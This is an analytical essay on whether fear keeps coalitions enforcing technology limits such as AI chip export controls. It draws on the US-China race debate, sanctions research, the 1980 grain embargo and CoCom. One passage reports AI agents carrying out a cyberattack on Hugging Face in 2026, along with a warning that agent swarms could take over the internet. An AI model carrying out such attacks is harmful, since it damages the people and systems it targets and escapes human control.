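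Critics dispute that there is a single AI race. Kahl argues that the competition has split into several contests, over the best models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in machines and factories. He thinks the United States and China could each lead in some of them. In January 2026 he estimated that American companies had about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent, but he judged the difference between their best models marginal for many everyday uses. He and Jim Mitre had earlier counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, arguing that the race is not worth running.

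An older objection is that governments do feel they are racing, and that their fear of losing is the danger because it makes accidents more likely. A 2019 Foreign Affairs essay on the "AI arms race" warned that countries would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they believed others were about to. The essay dismissed the idea of a robot uprising and predicted that the real threat would come from people.

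*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, is the broadest survey of these arguments. It reviews 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. Some of the literature defends treating AI as a security issue because armed forces can use it and are investing in it. Critics mainly argue that the narrative exaggerates Chinese abilities and serves technology companies and defence contractors. Searching for that phrase probably brought in many critics, since someone who simply believes in the competition might never use it.

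The charge of exaggeration has become less convincing. One source that He and Heeks cite counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the leading American systems. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes the race on nearly opposite grounds. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that no lead lasts long enough to be worth much sacrifice. The two criticisms have very different consequences for enforcement, because there is less to fear if China is far behind, whereas if it is close behind despite the controls, there may be plenty to fear but less reason to think that denial works.

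### The race as a reason for fewer rules

Abiri mainly examines how the race narrative affects regulation at home. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. In 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. The same year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

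Abiri opposes this reasoning, but companies may sincerely believe it, and he and Heeks note that some critics accept that they may. Whatever the motive, the pattern matters for AI limits. A company that invokes China to avoid rules on its own models benefits from the fear without losing anything, while an exporter that has to refuse Chinese orders loses a lot of business. Companies are therefore likely to do plenty of lobbying that keeps fear of China alive, but much less that asks governments to act on it by enforcing export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who lobbied for the H200 sales, has also described the risks of AI as overblown.

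One weakness of the narrative as an argument against rules is that it depends on the rival having none. In November 2026 Trump said that China had no restrictions of the kind under discussion in the United States. Chinese law does regulate AI, and the texts that Guo and Zhang analysed contain many requirements to label generated content, test systems and file them with the authorities. But those rules mainly protect political order, so they may do little to reassure Americans who worry about a dangerous model.

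### What opinion polls can show

Polls suggest that public worry about AI can rise quickly and then stay high. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar, and was still 50 percent in 2025, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). This does not fit well with the idea that everyday use makes people calmer.

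By contrast, *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025) found that 33 percent of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42 percent a year earlier. The interviews took place about two months after DeepSeek's release, which politicians had called a wake-up call. Many things affect how Americans see China, and the question did not mention AI, but an impressive Chinese model evidently did not cause general alarm.

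Concern about AI varies more between countries than it has over time. The center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. If a South Korean government gave up sales of high-bandwidth memory because of AI's dangers, it would be asking voters to accept the lost sales because of a fear that few of them seem to share.

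None of these poll questions measures fear of Chinese AI directly. Ministers and officials, rather than voters, usually decide export licences, and their fears can differ from the public's. Polls are therefore a better guide to how much public support ministers have than to what they believe. He and Heeks report that Japan and South Korea, both American military allies, appear reluctant to fully support export controls on Chinese companies.

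### Alarms that proved exaggerated

Some fears end when people discover they were mistaken. Critics of the race narrative often cite the "missile gap", and He and Heeks repeat the comparison. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, after about four years of alarm over the gap, the agencies had satellite photographs and estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers.

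The policy lasted much longer. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles long after officials knew that the missile gap was in its favour. The Soviet Union was still an adversary, and by then the programme had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress. Export controls would be harder to sustain because they take business away from the companies that have to apply them, whereas a missile programme pays its contractors.

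Allies can partly accept a claim about a threat and still reject the proposed response, as France and Germany did over Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003. The US Congress authorised war in October 2002. The next month the UN Security Council voted unanimously to demand new inspections, so even sceptical governments took the possible danger seriously. France and Germany then refused to support an invasion. American-led investigators reported in 2004 that Iraq had held no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began.

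By then Spain had already withdrawn its troops, after an election that brought opponents of the war to power. The damage to the credibility of later warnings lasted longer. In August 2013, the British government asked Parliament to support military action over chemical weapons in Syria and lost by 285 votes to 272, even though the evidence was much stronger than it had been for Iraq. The prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion.

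Claims about a race in AI are harder to disprove than claims about missiles or chemical weapons. Investigators could search Iraq and find nothing. But supporters of the AI controls can say the controls are working if China falls further behind, and that the danger has grown if it catches up. This may help the fear of losing the race last even when predictions turn out wrong. Warnings that give a date are easier to disprove, and 2030 is close enough for people to remember what companies said about it.

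### Trump in the autumn of 2026

A leader's public position can change much faster than a rival's abilities. On 13 September 2026, Ingham's *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had just called for slower development. The next day, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

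Five days later Trump announced a new "AI Force" while still calling the fears a hoax (ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026)). At the end of the month he met AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. On 4 October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the force, by then called the Super Intelligence Force. Its stated purpose was to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests (ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026)).

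Trump had softened his position by 8 November, telling CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." He was open to working on them with Democrats, provided the guardrails did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

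Not every statement was a change of policy. In the September posts Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing bad or "potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Domestic politics may explain part of the November tone. AI had become a political liability, and the interview in CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) took place after Republican losses in the midterm elections.

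Trump's attitude to the dangers of AI changed over those ten weeks, while he remained concerned about falling behind China throughout. That concern did not lead his administration to consistently deny chips to China, since it was licensing H200 sales to Chinese companies that autumn. An ally trying to judge American resolve from the president's speeches would have found his fear of China constant but his willingness to limit AI unpredictable, and would have had good reason to look at the licences instead.

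### Do incidents and breakthroughs renew alarm?

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an American AI company. Amodei cited the attack in September as a reason to slow down, and warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that competition with other countries could not justify recklessness. Trump dismissed the fears, but within three weeks he had a task force and a voluntary agreement with the companies. The attack seems to have made AI risk a higher priority even though Trump rejected Amodei and Altman's account of it.

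The incident did little to strengthen the case for denying chips to China, because the attacking system was American. An incident like this feeds fear of losing control of AI. It would add to the fear that holds the chip coalition together only if a Chinese system caused the harm, or people believed one had. It can therefore weaken chip denial if it draws officials' attention to their own companies, while making limits that bind everyone look more sensible.

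Repeated attacks could also reduce alarm. If companies can repair the damage each time, officials may come to see attacks as routine, much as they see ordinary computer crime. Enforcement need not weaken if regulators set up regular inspections while alarm was still high. But a voluntary agreement creates no inspectors, and once the public is used to attacks, it may be too late to win support for stronger rules.

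Breakthroughs by a rival have a more direct effect on fear of losing the race, and DeepSeek's model of January 2025 is the clearest example so far. He and Heeks describe how policy analysts and technology executives insisted that America must win, and how export controls remained a central issue in Washington. In the earlier rule's terms, the model raised L, the loss that Americans expected from Chinese AI. It also led many commentators to conclude that China could catch up despite the controls, which lowers q, the share of the loss that enforcement can prevent. American officials replied that DeepSeek had relied on chips it had bought earlier, obtained through shell companies or used in data centres abroad. Anyone who accepted that explanation had a reason to enforce the controls more strictly.

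## Do sanctions imposed for security reasons last longer than others?

Since 1950, governments have used sanctions to stop wars and terrorism, but also to defend human rights and win policy concessions. If fear keeps governments enforcing sanctions, those imposed for security reasons should last longer than the others, but there is little statistical evidence that they do. Sanctions against hostile states tend to last longer, but those states also concede less, and a sanction that never achieves its aim can stay in place for decades even if nobody is very afraid.

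### How long sanctions last

The fullest record is the Global Sanctions Database, which lists 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) report in *Economic Sanctions* that senders lift many of these sanctions soon after imposing them but keep a few for decades. Completed sanctions from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average, those from the 1960s about 9 years, and those from the 2010s 2.7 years.

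The average for the 2010s covers only sanctions that had already ended, so these averages do not mean that senders now give up five times as fast. A sanction imposed in 2015 could have ended by 2023 only if it lasted eight years or less. Suppose governments imposed ten sanctions in 2015, of which four will last two years and six will last twenty. In 2023 the completed sanctions would average two years, although the average for all ten is 12.8. The same bias affects the older figures much less, because only 5.4 percent of sanctions from the 1950s are still in force, compared with 95 percent of those from the 2020s.

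Ordinary sanctions may also burden the sender less than AI limits would. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the economic losses to senders are usually small and short-lived, partly because senders tend to be larger than their targets and can choose what to restrict. Complete trade embargoes affected about 3 percent of all pairs of countries in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1 percent since 2003. Even if most sanctions lasted a long time, that would be weak evidence about how long a coalition would enforce a restriction that causes it larger losses every year.

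### Who gave in?

A sanction can end because the target complied or because the sender gave up, though only the sender can end denial. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023) separated the two endings in *On the Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, using 539 sanctions from the database, all of which began between 1994 and 2018. The average duration was 4.75 years, and 362 of the sanctions had ended. They counted 76 percent of these endings as compliance, including partial successes and negotiated settlements, and the rest, which were failures, as the sender giving up.

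Their method, a competing-risk model, treats each year of each sanction as a separate observation. In any year the sanction continues, the target complies or the sender gives up. The probability of ending j in year t is

h_j(t) = exp(γ_j(t) + β_j·x(t)) / [1 + exp(γ₁(t) + β₁·x(t)) + exp(γ₂(t) + β₂·x(t))]

where j is 1 for compliance and 2 for giving up. The term x(t) stands for the features of the sanction and its target in that year, and β_j measures how strongly each feature affects that ending. The term γ_j(t) lets the probability change as the sanction gets older. Because each ending has its own β, a feature can make compliance more likely without making the sender any more likely to give up. Unfinished sanctions contribute all the years they have survived, which avoids the bias in averages of completed cases.

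In total, senders gave up about 87 times in 2,459 years of sanctions, or in 3.5 percent of years, while targets complied in about 11 percent. If targets never complied and senders kept giving up at the same rate, half of all sanctions would still be in force after 19 years. This estimate is rough, because a sender facing an obstinate target might give up sooner, but it is a fairer benchmark for denial than the usual average of about five years. The American chip controls have lasted four years, which is unremarkable by that benchmark.

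The estimates below compare sanctions with a single aim to sanctions with several. A figure of 2 means that, in a given year, the odds of that kind of ending, relative to the sanctions continuing, were twice as high. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Aim of the sanction | Target complies | Sender gives up |
|---|---|---|
| War (usually to end one) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.4) | 1.8 (0.9 to 3.9) |
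| Terrorism | 0.4 (0.1 to 1.1) | 1.8 (0.5 to 6.9) |
| Human rights | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.0) | 2.1 (1.0 to 4.4) |
| Democracy | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.0) | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Policy or regime change | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.9) | 0.7 (0.3 to 2.1) |

If security aims made senders more persistent, the figures for war and terrorism in the last column would be below 1. Both are about 1.8, though neither differs significantly from 1. Caetano and colleagues single out human rights because it is the only aim with a statistically significant effect on giving up. But its estimate is close to the one for war and about as uncertain, so the study does not show that senders abandon human-rights sanctions sooner than sanctions over wars.

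This directly compares the endings of sanctions with different stated aims, but it is weaker evidence about fear. A government may sanction the parties to a distant civil war without feeling threatened by any of them. Governments also often state several aims at once. Felbermayr and colleagues found that about a quarter of the pairs of countries under sanctions in 2023 had both security and other aims. In the model, such cases are part of the baseline group with which each single aim is compared. Neither study measures how dangerous the sender believed the target to be.

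The form of the sanction seems to matter more than its aim. The odds that senders gave up were 3.4 times as high for trade sanctions alone, and 5.2 times as high for travel bans alone, as for sanctions that combined several types. Export controls on chips restrict trade, so they may also be more likely to be abandoned. The evidence on travel bans is less consistent, since Felbermayr and colleagues report that senders are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions, perhaps because these sanctions cost senders so little.

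Senders were also more likely to give up when the target was more open to the world economy. A ten-point rise in an index of the target's legal and policy openness raised the odds of giving up by about 60 percent. The paper's abstract states that democracy in the target also makes giving up more likely, and Felbermayr and colleagues repeat this, but the detailed estimates have the opposite sign. Because both measures describe the target, they cannot show whether democratic or trade-dependent senders give up sooner.

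One result seems to contradict enforcement fatigue. Senders' odds of giving up were about 5.5 times as high in the first two years as after the eighth. This is probably because less committed governments leave early, so most sanctions that reach their ninth year belong to determined senders. Each sender could still be growing tired. Caetano and colleagues cite research by Valentin Krustev and Clifton Morgan, who found that bargaining with the target explains most short episodes, while domestic shifts caused by rising costs matter more in long ones. The danger for AI limits is closer to that pattern, because their costs will probably rise.

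### Why coalitions disappoint

Coalitions are also weak because one member's departure can persuade others to leave. Drezner (2000) studied this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, using data on sanctions from 1914 to 1990. The sanctions lasted about five years on average, but 70 percent lasted less than five years, and the most common duration was less than one. In 61 of the 110 cases in his main analysis, the country leading the sanctions had no help from other countries, and it had significant cooperation in only ten.

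Earlier researchers had found, to their surprise, that sanctions with more international support did no better than others and sometimes did worse. Drezner tested three explanations. Countries imposing sanctions might seek partners mainly in disputes where neither side would compromise. They might recruit partners by appealing to a principle, such as the inviolability of borders, and then be unable to settle for less. Or the coalition might form easily but fail to enforce what it had agreed.

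He found no significant support for the first two. The third fitted the data better. When no international organization backed the sanctions, targets conceded less to broader coalitions than to narrower ones, and less than they conceded to a state acting alone. When an organization such as the UN did back them, targets tended to concede more as cooperation increased.

The harm from ad hoc coalitions is clearer than the benefit from organizations. Compared with a sender acting alone, the broadest ad hoc coalition does about 1.8 points worse on the scale of Drezner's statistical model, while an equally broad coalition backed by an organization does only about 0.5 points better. The 0.5-point figure is based partly on a very imprecise estimate, and organizations backed the sanctions in only 24 cases.

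Drezner concluded that the coalitions were undermined by governments backsliding rather than by smugglers. If smugglers were to blame, broader coalitions should not have hurt their targets more than narrow ones did. But the cost to the target rose from about 1 percent of its national product with no cooperation to 3.6 percent with significant cooperation, and it was 3.3 percent even without an organization's support. A target that expects the coalition to break down has a good reason to wait. An organization can discourage backsliding by paying wavering members, reassuring them that the others are still enforcing the sanctions, and giving leaders an argument to use against their own exporters.

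This is an inference from what targets conceded, since Drezner did not track how long each member enforced. In his analysis of how long sanctions lasted, neither the breadth of cooperation nor an organization's support had a significant effect. His study is therefore better evidence that targets exploit loose coalitions than that loose coalitions end sooner. Caetano and colleagues offer a little more support for the role of organizations. In their data, the odds of giving up on UN sanctions were about 15 percent of those for a typical country acting alone. For other coalitions, the estimated odds were about 1.5 times those for a typical country acting alone, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

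### The grain embargo

Drezner's main example of backsliding is the American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union, which President Carter announced in January 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later, representatives of Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina met and promised to limit their own sales and not to take advantage of the embargo. None of them approved of the invasion. Argentina was the most reluctant, and according to Drezner it agreed because it believed the others wanted to cooperate.

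A few days later, the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price for grain. The Argentine agriculture minister said his country would not join the embargo, and in April Argentina signed a five-year agreement to supply grain. Australia and then Canada also began to sell more. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain in 1980. Ronald Reagan, who had promised during his election campaign to lift the embargo, did so in April 1981, three months after taking office, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

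The collapse is easy to explain with the rule for a single member, in which a state compares the harm its enforcement prevents with the trade it gives up. Grain is much the same from any country, and several countries had plenty to sell. Once Argentina was supplying the Soviet Union, a Canadian refusal prevented very little, however much Canadians disliked the invasion. Sellers who refused also gave up more money because of the Soviet premium. Argentina had no particular reason to feel threatened by Soviet troops in Afghanistan, so it had little fear to weigh against the money.

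American farmers were giving up sales too, and Reagan's campaign promise shows that the embargo was unpopular with voters he wanted to win over. The embargo might have ended in 1981 even if Argentina had kept its word. When other countries backslid, it became harder to defend, because opponents could say that farmers were losing money while the Soviet Union got its grain anyway.

### Iraq and Russia

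Two longer campaigns show that how long a restriction formally lasts can differ from how long it is enforced. The UN Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The coalition had the backing of an international organization, as Drezner recommends, and it made side payments to Jordan, Turkey and other neighbours to keep them enforcing the embargo.

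Support for the embargo on Iraq nevertheless weakened during the 1990s. Iraq had left Kuwait, its army was much weaker after the 1991 war, and UN inspectors were dismantling its weapons programmes. France and Russia argued for easing the embargo. Reports that it was killing large numbers of children, which later research has disputed, turned many people against it. From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and much trade took place outside that programme. By the end of 2000, flights to Baghdad had resumed and Syria was importing Iraqi oil through a pipeline.

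The embargo on Iraq formally lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed the government. The original resolution had no end date, so lifting the embargo required a Security Council vote, which the United States or Britain could veto. A database would record nearly thirteen years of sanctions, although some members had stopped enforcing them properly long before. This decline in enforcement fits the theory that coalitions weaken as a threat recedes. Humanitarian concern and commercial interest would explain it just as well, and all three probably contributed.

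Unlike the Iraq embargo, the European Union's economic sanctions on Russia expire unless every member government agrees to renew them, so a renewal is better evidence of continued support than the embargo's survival was. The EU first imposed them in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and expanded them greatly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In June 2026 it extended them to 31 July 2027, according to BlackSeaNews' *Офіційно*. EU leaders chose a twelve-month extension instead of the usual six, according to Ukrinform's *Лідери ЄС погодилися продовжити санкції проти РФ на рік замість 6 місяців*. The longer extension may show confidence in the policy, but it also halves how often a single government can block renewal.

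The EU has also kept tightening its sanctions on Russia. On 12 October 2026 its foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organizations to the sanctions list, the largest expansion since the full-scale war began. More than half of the new entries were linked to the production of ballistic missiles, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026). Four days earlier, the EU had extended for a year separate sanctions on people responsible for Russian efforts to destabilize the EU, its members and its partners, as the Council of the EU announced in *Russia's hybrid activities* (2026).

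Meanwhile, the United States has eased pressure on Russia. From January 2025, the Trump administration stalled updates to the enforcement of Russia sanctions against companies in third countries (Sabatini and Isard, *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, 2025). In October 2026, Trump waived nearly all the substantive measures in a new bipartisan law on Russia, according to Raufoglu's *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*. That month his administration also extended a sanctions waiver for the Russian oil company Lukoil into 2027 (Euronews, *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil*, 2026). The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the waiver of the new law's main measures regrettable (The Brussels Times, *EU condemns US waiver of Russia sanctions, warns of weakened global pressure*, 2026).

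American pressure therefore cannot explain why the EU is still enforcing its sanctions. The EU is much closer to Russia than the United States is and has more to fear from it, and it has enforced for longer. Among the cases considered here, this is the best evidence that fear can sustain enforcement after the leading state has lost interest.

Europe's sanctions on Russia are a less encouraging precedent for AI limits than their duration suggests. The war renews Europeans' fear every day, and the sanctions have become easier to bear as European companies have found other suppliers and customers. A coalition that limits AI would probably face a danger that few people can see and find its limits harder to bear as the AI market grows.

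If fear explains the EU's persistence, members near Russia should also enforce sanctions more strictly than distant ones, but the evidence is thin. Constantinos Syropoulos and others, cited by Felbermayr and colleagues, found that the 2014 sanctions had very different effects across EU members. But a country's trade with Russia can fall for many reasons, so this doesn't show which governments enforce best. Distance also seems to be only part of the explanation for how governments view the sanctions. Poland and the Baltic states have pressed for tougher measures, but the governments of Hungary and Slovakia, which are far closer to Russia than Portugal is, have raised some of the strongest objections. Both countries relied heavily on Russian oil, so they had more to lose.

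### Why long sanctions do not prove fear

Drezner's study comes closest to testing whether fear makes sanctions last. He classed relations between sender and target before the dispute as hostile, neutral or friendly. Sanctions lasted about 1.7 times as long with each step towards hostility (95 percent interval 1.2 to 2.3). On this estimate, a sanction against an enemy lasts nearly three times as long as one against a friend.

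Hostile targets also made significantly smaller concessions in the same data, which suggests another explanation. They may expect to face the sender again and worry that giving way once will invite more demands. A sanction ends when the target complies or the sender gives up, so if hostile targets rarely comply, sanctions against them last longer on average even if senders are no more determined than usual.

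Sanctions against hostile targets can last several times as long as those against friendly ones, even if senders are equally likely to give up on both. Suppose that senders give up in 4 percent of years whatever the target. If friendly targets comply in 21 percent of years, a quarter of the sanctions against them end each year, and the average duration is four years. If hostile targets comply in only 1 percent of years, 5 percent of the sanctions against them end each year, and the average is twenty years.

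To tell whether sanctions last because the sender is afraid or because the target is stubborn, a study would need to measure hostility and record whether the sanctions ended because the sender gave up or because the target complied. Drezner did only the first, and Caetano and colleagues did only the second. In Drezner's data, sanctions over territory, colonies or the target's use of force against another country lasted no longer than others, which is evidence against a simple link between security and duration.

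When a threat of sanctions works, no sanction is imposed or recorded, so the data overrepresent targets that had already refused to give way. Caetano and colleagues cite Patrick Weber and Gerald Schneider's argument that this selection makes American sanctions look less successful than European ones.

Selection can also hide the effect of fear. A frightened government may accept an expensive restriction that it would never consider against a less dangerous target, and the expense then gives it a reason to stop early. Caetano and colleagues describe research finding that German financial sanctions between 1999 and 2014 mostly fell on countries of little importance to the German economy, with Russia among the exceptions. If frightening targets attract the most expensive sanctions, a simple comparison of durations could understate the effect of fear. The averages alone don't show whether this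 bias is larger than the one from stubborn targets.

A fairer comparison keeps the sender and the target the same. The grain embargo on the Soviet Union lasted fifteen months, while CoCom, the Western embargo on strategic technology for the same country, had begun three decades earlier and continued until 1994. Hostility towards the Soviet Union cannot by itself explain the difference. The technology's military value might explain it, but so might the availability of other suppliers, since the Soviet Union could buy grain from Argentina but had far fewer places to buy advanced machines.

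## How far did fear of the Soviet Union hold the Western technology embargo together?

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is a favorable case for the idea that fear can keep a coalition enforcing limits on technology. From 1949 to 1994 its members restricted sales to the Soviet Union, which they had also formed military alliances to resist. They gave up little by doing so, since *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) puts their trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, at no more than 10 percent of their total trade. If enforcement wavered even under these conditions, a coalition with less fear and more to lose should expect weaker enforcement.

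### How the committee worked

CoCom had no treaty. The United States, Britain and France agreed on the general idea and held secret talks with other European governments. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members and eventually grew to seventeen. In its 1979 study *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that the founders ever wrote their agreement down. In a 1987 statement, now in the Reagan Library, the White House gave the reason for the embargo: the West relied on having better weapons than the Soviet Union, and CoCom protected that advantage.

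Mid-level diplomats and technical specialists met in Paris to maintain CoCom's lists of weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and jet engines. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and every other member had to agree.

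The committee could not punish anyone. A government that failed to win its approval could still declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale, but an American official told the OTA that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. Governments more often avoided bringing contentious sales to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

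Changes to the embargo list required unanimity, so adding an item took the consent of the least worried government, while removing one took the consent of the most worried, usually the United States. Items added in a crisis could therefore stay on the list long after most members had stopped caring about them. A panel of the US National Academies (1987), in *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, warned that a single objection could force the other members to profess support for controls that they then undermined through lax enforcement.

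CoCom's secrecy protected it from voters. West German officials told the OTA that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation, partly because France would refuse to acknowledge it publicly. The European members mostly avoided asking the public to accept the embargo, so the fear that mattered for CoCom was that felt by ministers and officials.

### Korea, China and the first relaxation

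The length of the embargo list is a rough measure of how strict the embargo was. The OTA reproduced estimates of that length, which two researchers had pieced together from national lists and interviews. It also compared American aid to Western Europe with the region's trade with the East. These figures help show whether members feared the Soviet bloc or the loss of American money.

| Year | Items on the embargo list | US aid to Western Europe | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
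|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 86 (November) | $6.3 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1951 | 270 (November) | $2.9 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 1952 | 285 (January) | $2.4 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1953 | No figure | $4.1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 1954 | 265 (March), 170 (August) | $2.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1955 | No figure | $2.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

The OTA concluded that American economic leverage had created CoCom and held it together in its early years. Leverage may explain its creation, but fear fits the later figures better. The embargo list tripled between 1949 and 1951, while American aid fell by more than half. The Korean War began in June 1950, and during it the United States persuaded its allies to accept a broad embargo, according to Mastanduno's *The United States Defiant* (1991). The fighting stopped in July 1953. In 1954, members cut the list by more than a third in five months,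 although aid had just reached its highest level since 1949.

American aid could still have helped hold the embargo together. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the US government was to stop aid to countries that sold restricted goods to the Communist bloc. An explicit threat to withdraw a smaller sum may have secured more compliance than a larger sum given without such a threat. But no president ever cut off aid under the Act. The US Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether this was because allies complied or because Washington wanted to avoid a confrontation.

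China is a better test, because the same governments treated it differently from the Soviet Union. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the allies set up a China Committee, ChinCom, with stricter controls than CoCom's. Officials called this gap the China differential. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, describe CoCom as an instrument of long-term competition and ChinCom as a punishment for China's role in the war.

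Britain abandoned the differential in May 1957, nearly four years after the armistice. It had recognised the Communist government in 1950 and wanted the trade. British ministers also pointed out that the Soviet Union could buy the goods China could not, and pass them on. In the rule for a single member, Britain's fear of China (L) was small, and the harm prevented by its refusal to sell (q) was very small. The other allies soon followed, and ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body. The United States kept its total embargo on China until 1971.

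The allies had broken openly with their leader, the United States, over an enemy that it feared much more than they did. But they stayed in CoCom and kept controls on the Soviet Union, although they loosened them, and by July 1958 the list had fallen to 118 items. The United States kept its national controls close to their Korean War level.

### Détente and the return of alarm

During détente, which began in the late 1960s, the superpowers negotiated over arms and trade. The embargo list shrank only slightly, from 156 items in September 1969 to 149 in March 1976, but the number of exceptions grew. According to the OTA, CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, a rise far greater than inflation. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions reached the thousands each year, but the OTA's annual figures for 1974 to 1977 are lower, between about 840 and 1,650.

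CoCom refused only 12 of 1,380 requests to allow sales in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. Governments probably didn't submit the most hopeless cases, so these figures make CoCom look more permissive than it was. The 1977 refusals also show that the remaining worry was mainly American, since the United States objected to 30 of the 31 sales refused.

Yet the United States also asked for the most exceptions. It obtained about half of those approved between 1971 and 1975, partly because American companies dominated the market for computers, which accounted for much of the exceptions' value. Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell machines for making precision ball bearings that probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the rules altogether.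 Washington had difficulty persuading its allies that a sale was dangerous while it was seeking permission for similar sales.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 reversed the trend. The United States persuaded its partners to allow no further exceptions for sales of generally embargoed goods to the Soviet Union. This policy lasted until 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan, far longer than the grain embargo that the invasion also prompted.

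The contrast suggests that members would keep refusing to sell goods that strengthened the Soviet army, even when they would not withhold ordinary goods to punish the Soviet Union. But fear was not the only difference between the two cases. CoCom also faced fewer outside suppliers and already had lists of restricted goods and regular meetings, while the grain exporters had only a hurried promise to one another.

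In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years, and high-level meetings followed in 1983 and 1985. According to the National Academies panel, members tightened licensing, created a group of military advisers, and added robotics, software and equipment for making semiconductors to the list of controlled exports. They also removed simpler computers from the list, ending a ten-year argument. The panel judged the result "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect."

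American pressure, as well as fear, contributed to this tightening. Mastanduno describes how the United States applied its own export controls to West Germany and Japan to make them act faster, and used access to American technology as leverage over countries outside CoCom. American alarm gave the allies more reason to worry and also increased the pressure on them to comply, so it is hard to say how much of the tightening they would have chosen for themselves.

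In the 1950s CoCom's members treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union. In 1985 they agreed to speed up exceptions for China, which by then opposed the Soviet Union and had far better relations with the West. China still had a Communist government, so the members were evidently responding to the danger they saw rather than to ideology. West German officials had warned the US Office of Technology Assessment in 1979 that favouring China might destroy CoCom, but it did not.

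### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In the early 1980s, Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. CoCom did not forbid these sales. But Poland's Communist government declared martial law in December 1981, and President Reagan responded by barring American companies from supplying the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to companies in Europe.

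The extension was unusually aggressive. Mastanduno explains that it covered European subsidiaries of American companies and European companies that made equipment under American licences, including contracts they had already signed. The European Community protested that the measures violated international law. Lind and Mastanduno quote the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, saying Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister suggested that the policy might mark "the beginning of the end of the Atlantic Alliance."

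The British were angry partly because the sacrifice was unequal. The United States had lifted its grain embargo the year before and was selling wheat to the Soviet Union while telling British companies to abandon their contracts. Allies had reason to doubt how dangerous Soviet trade was when the United States was so willing to profit from it.

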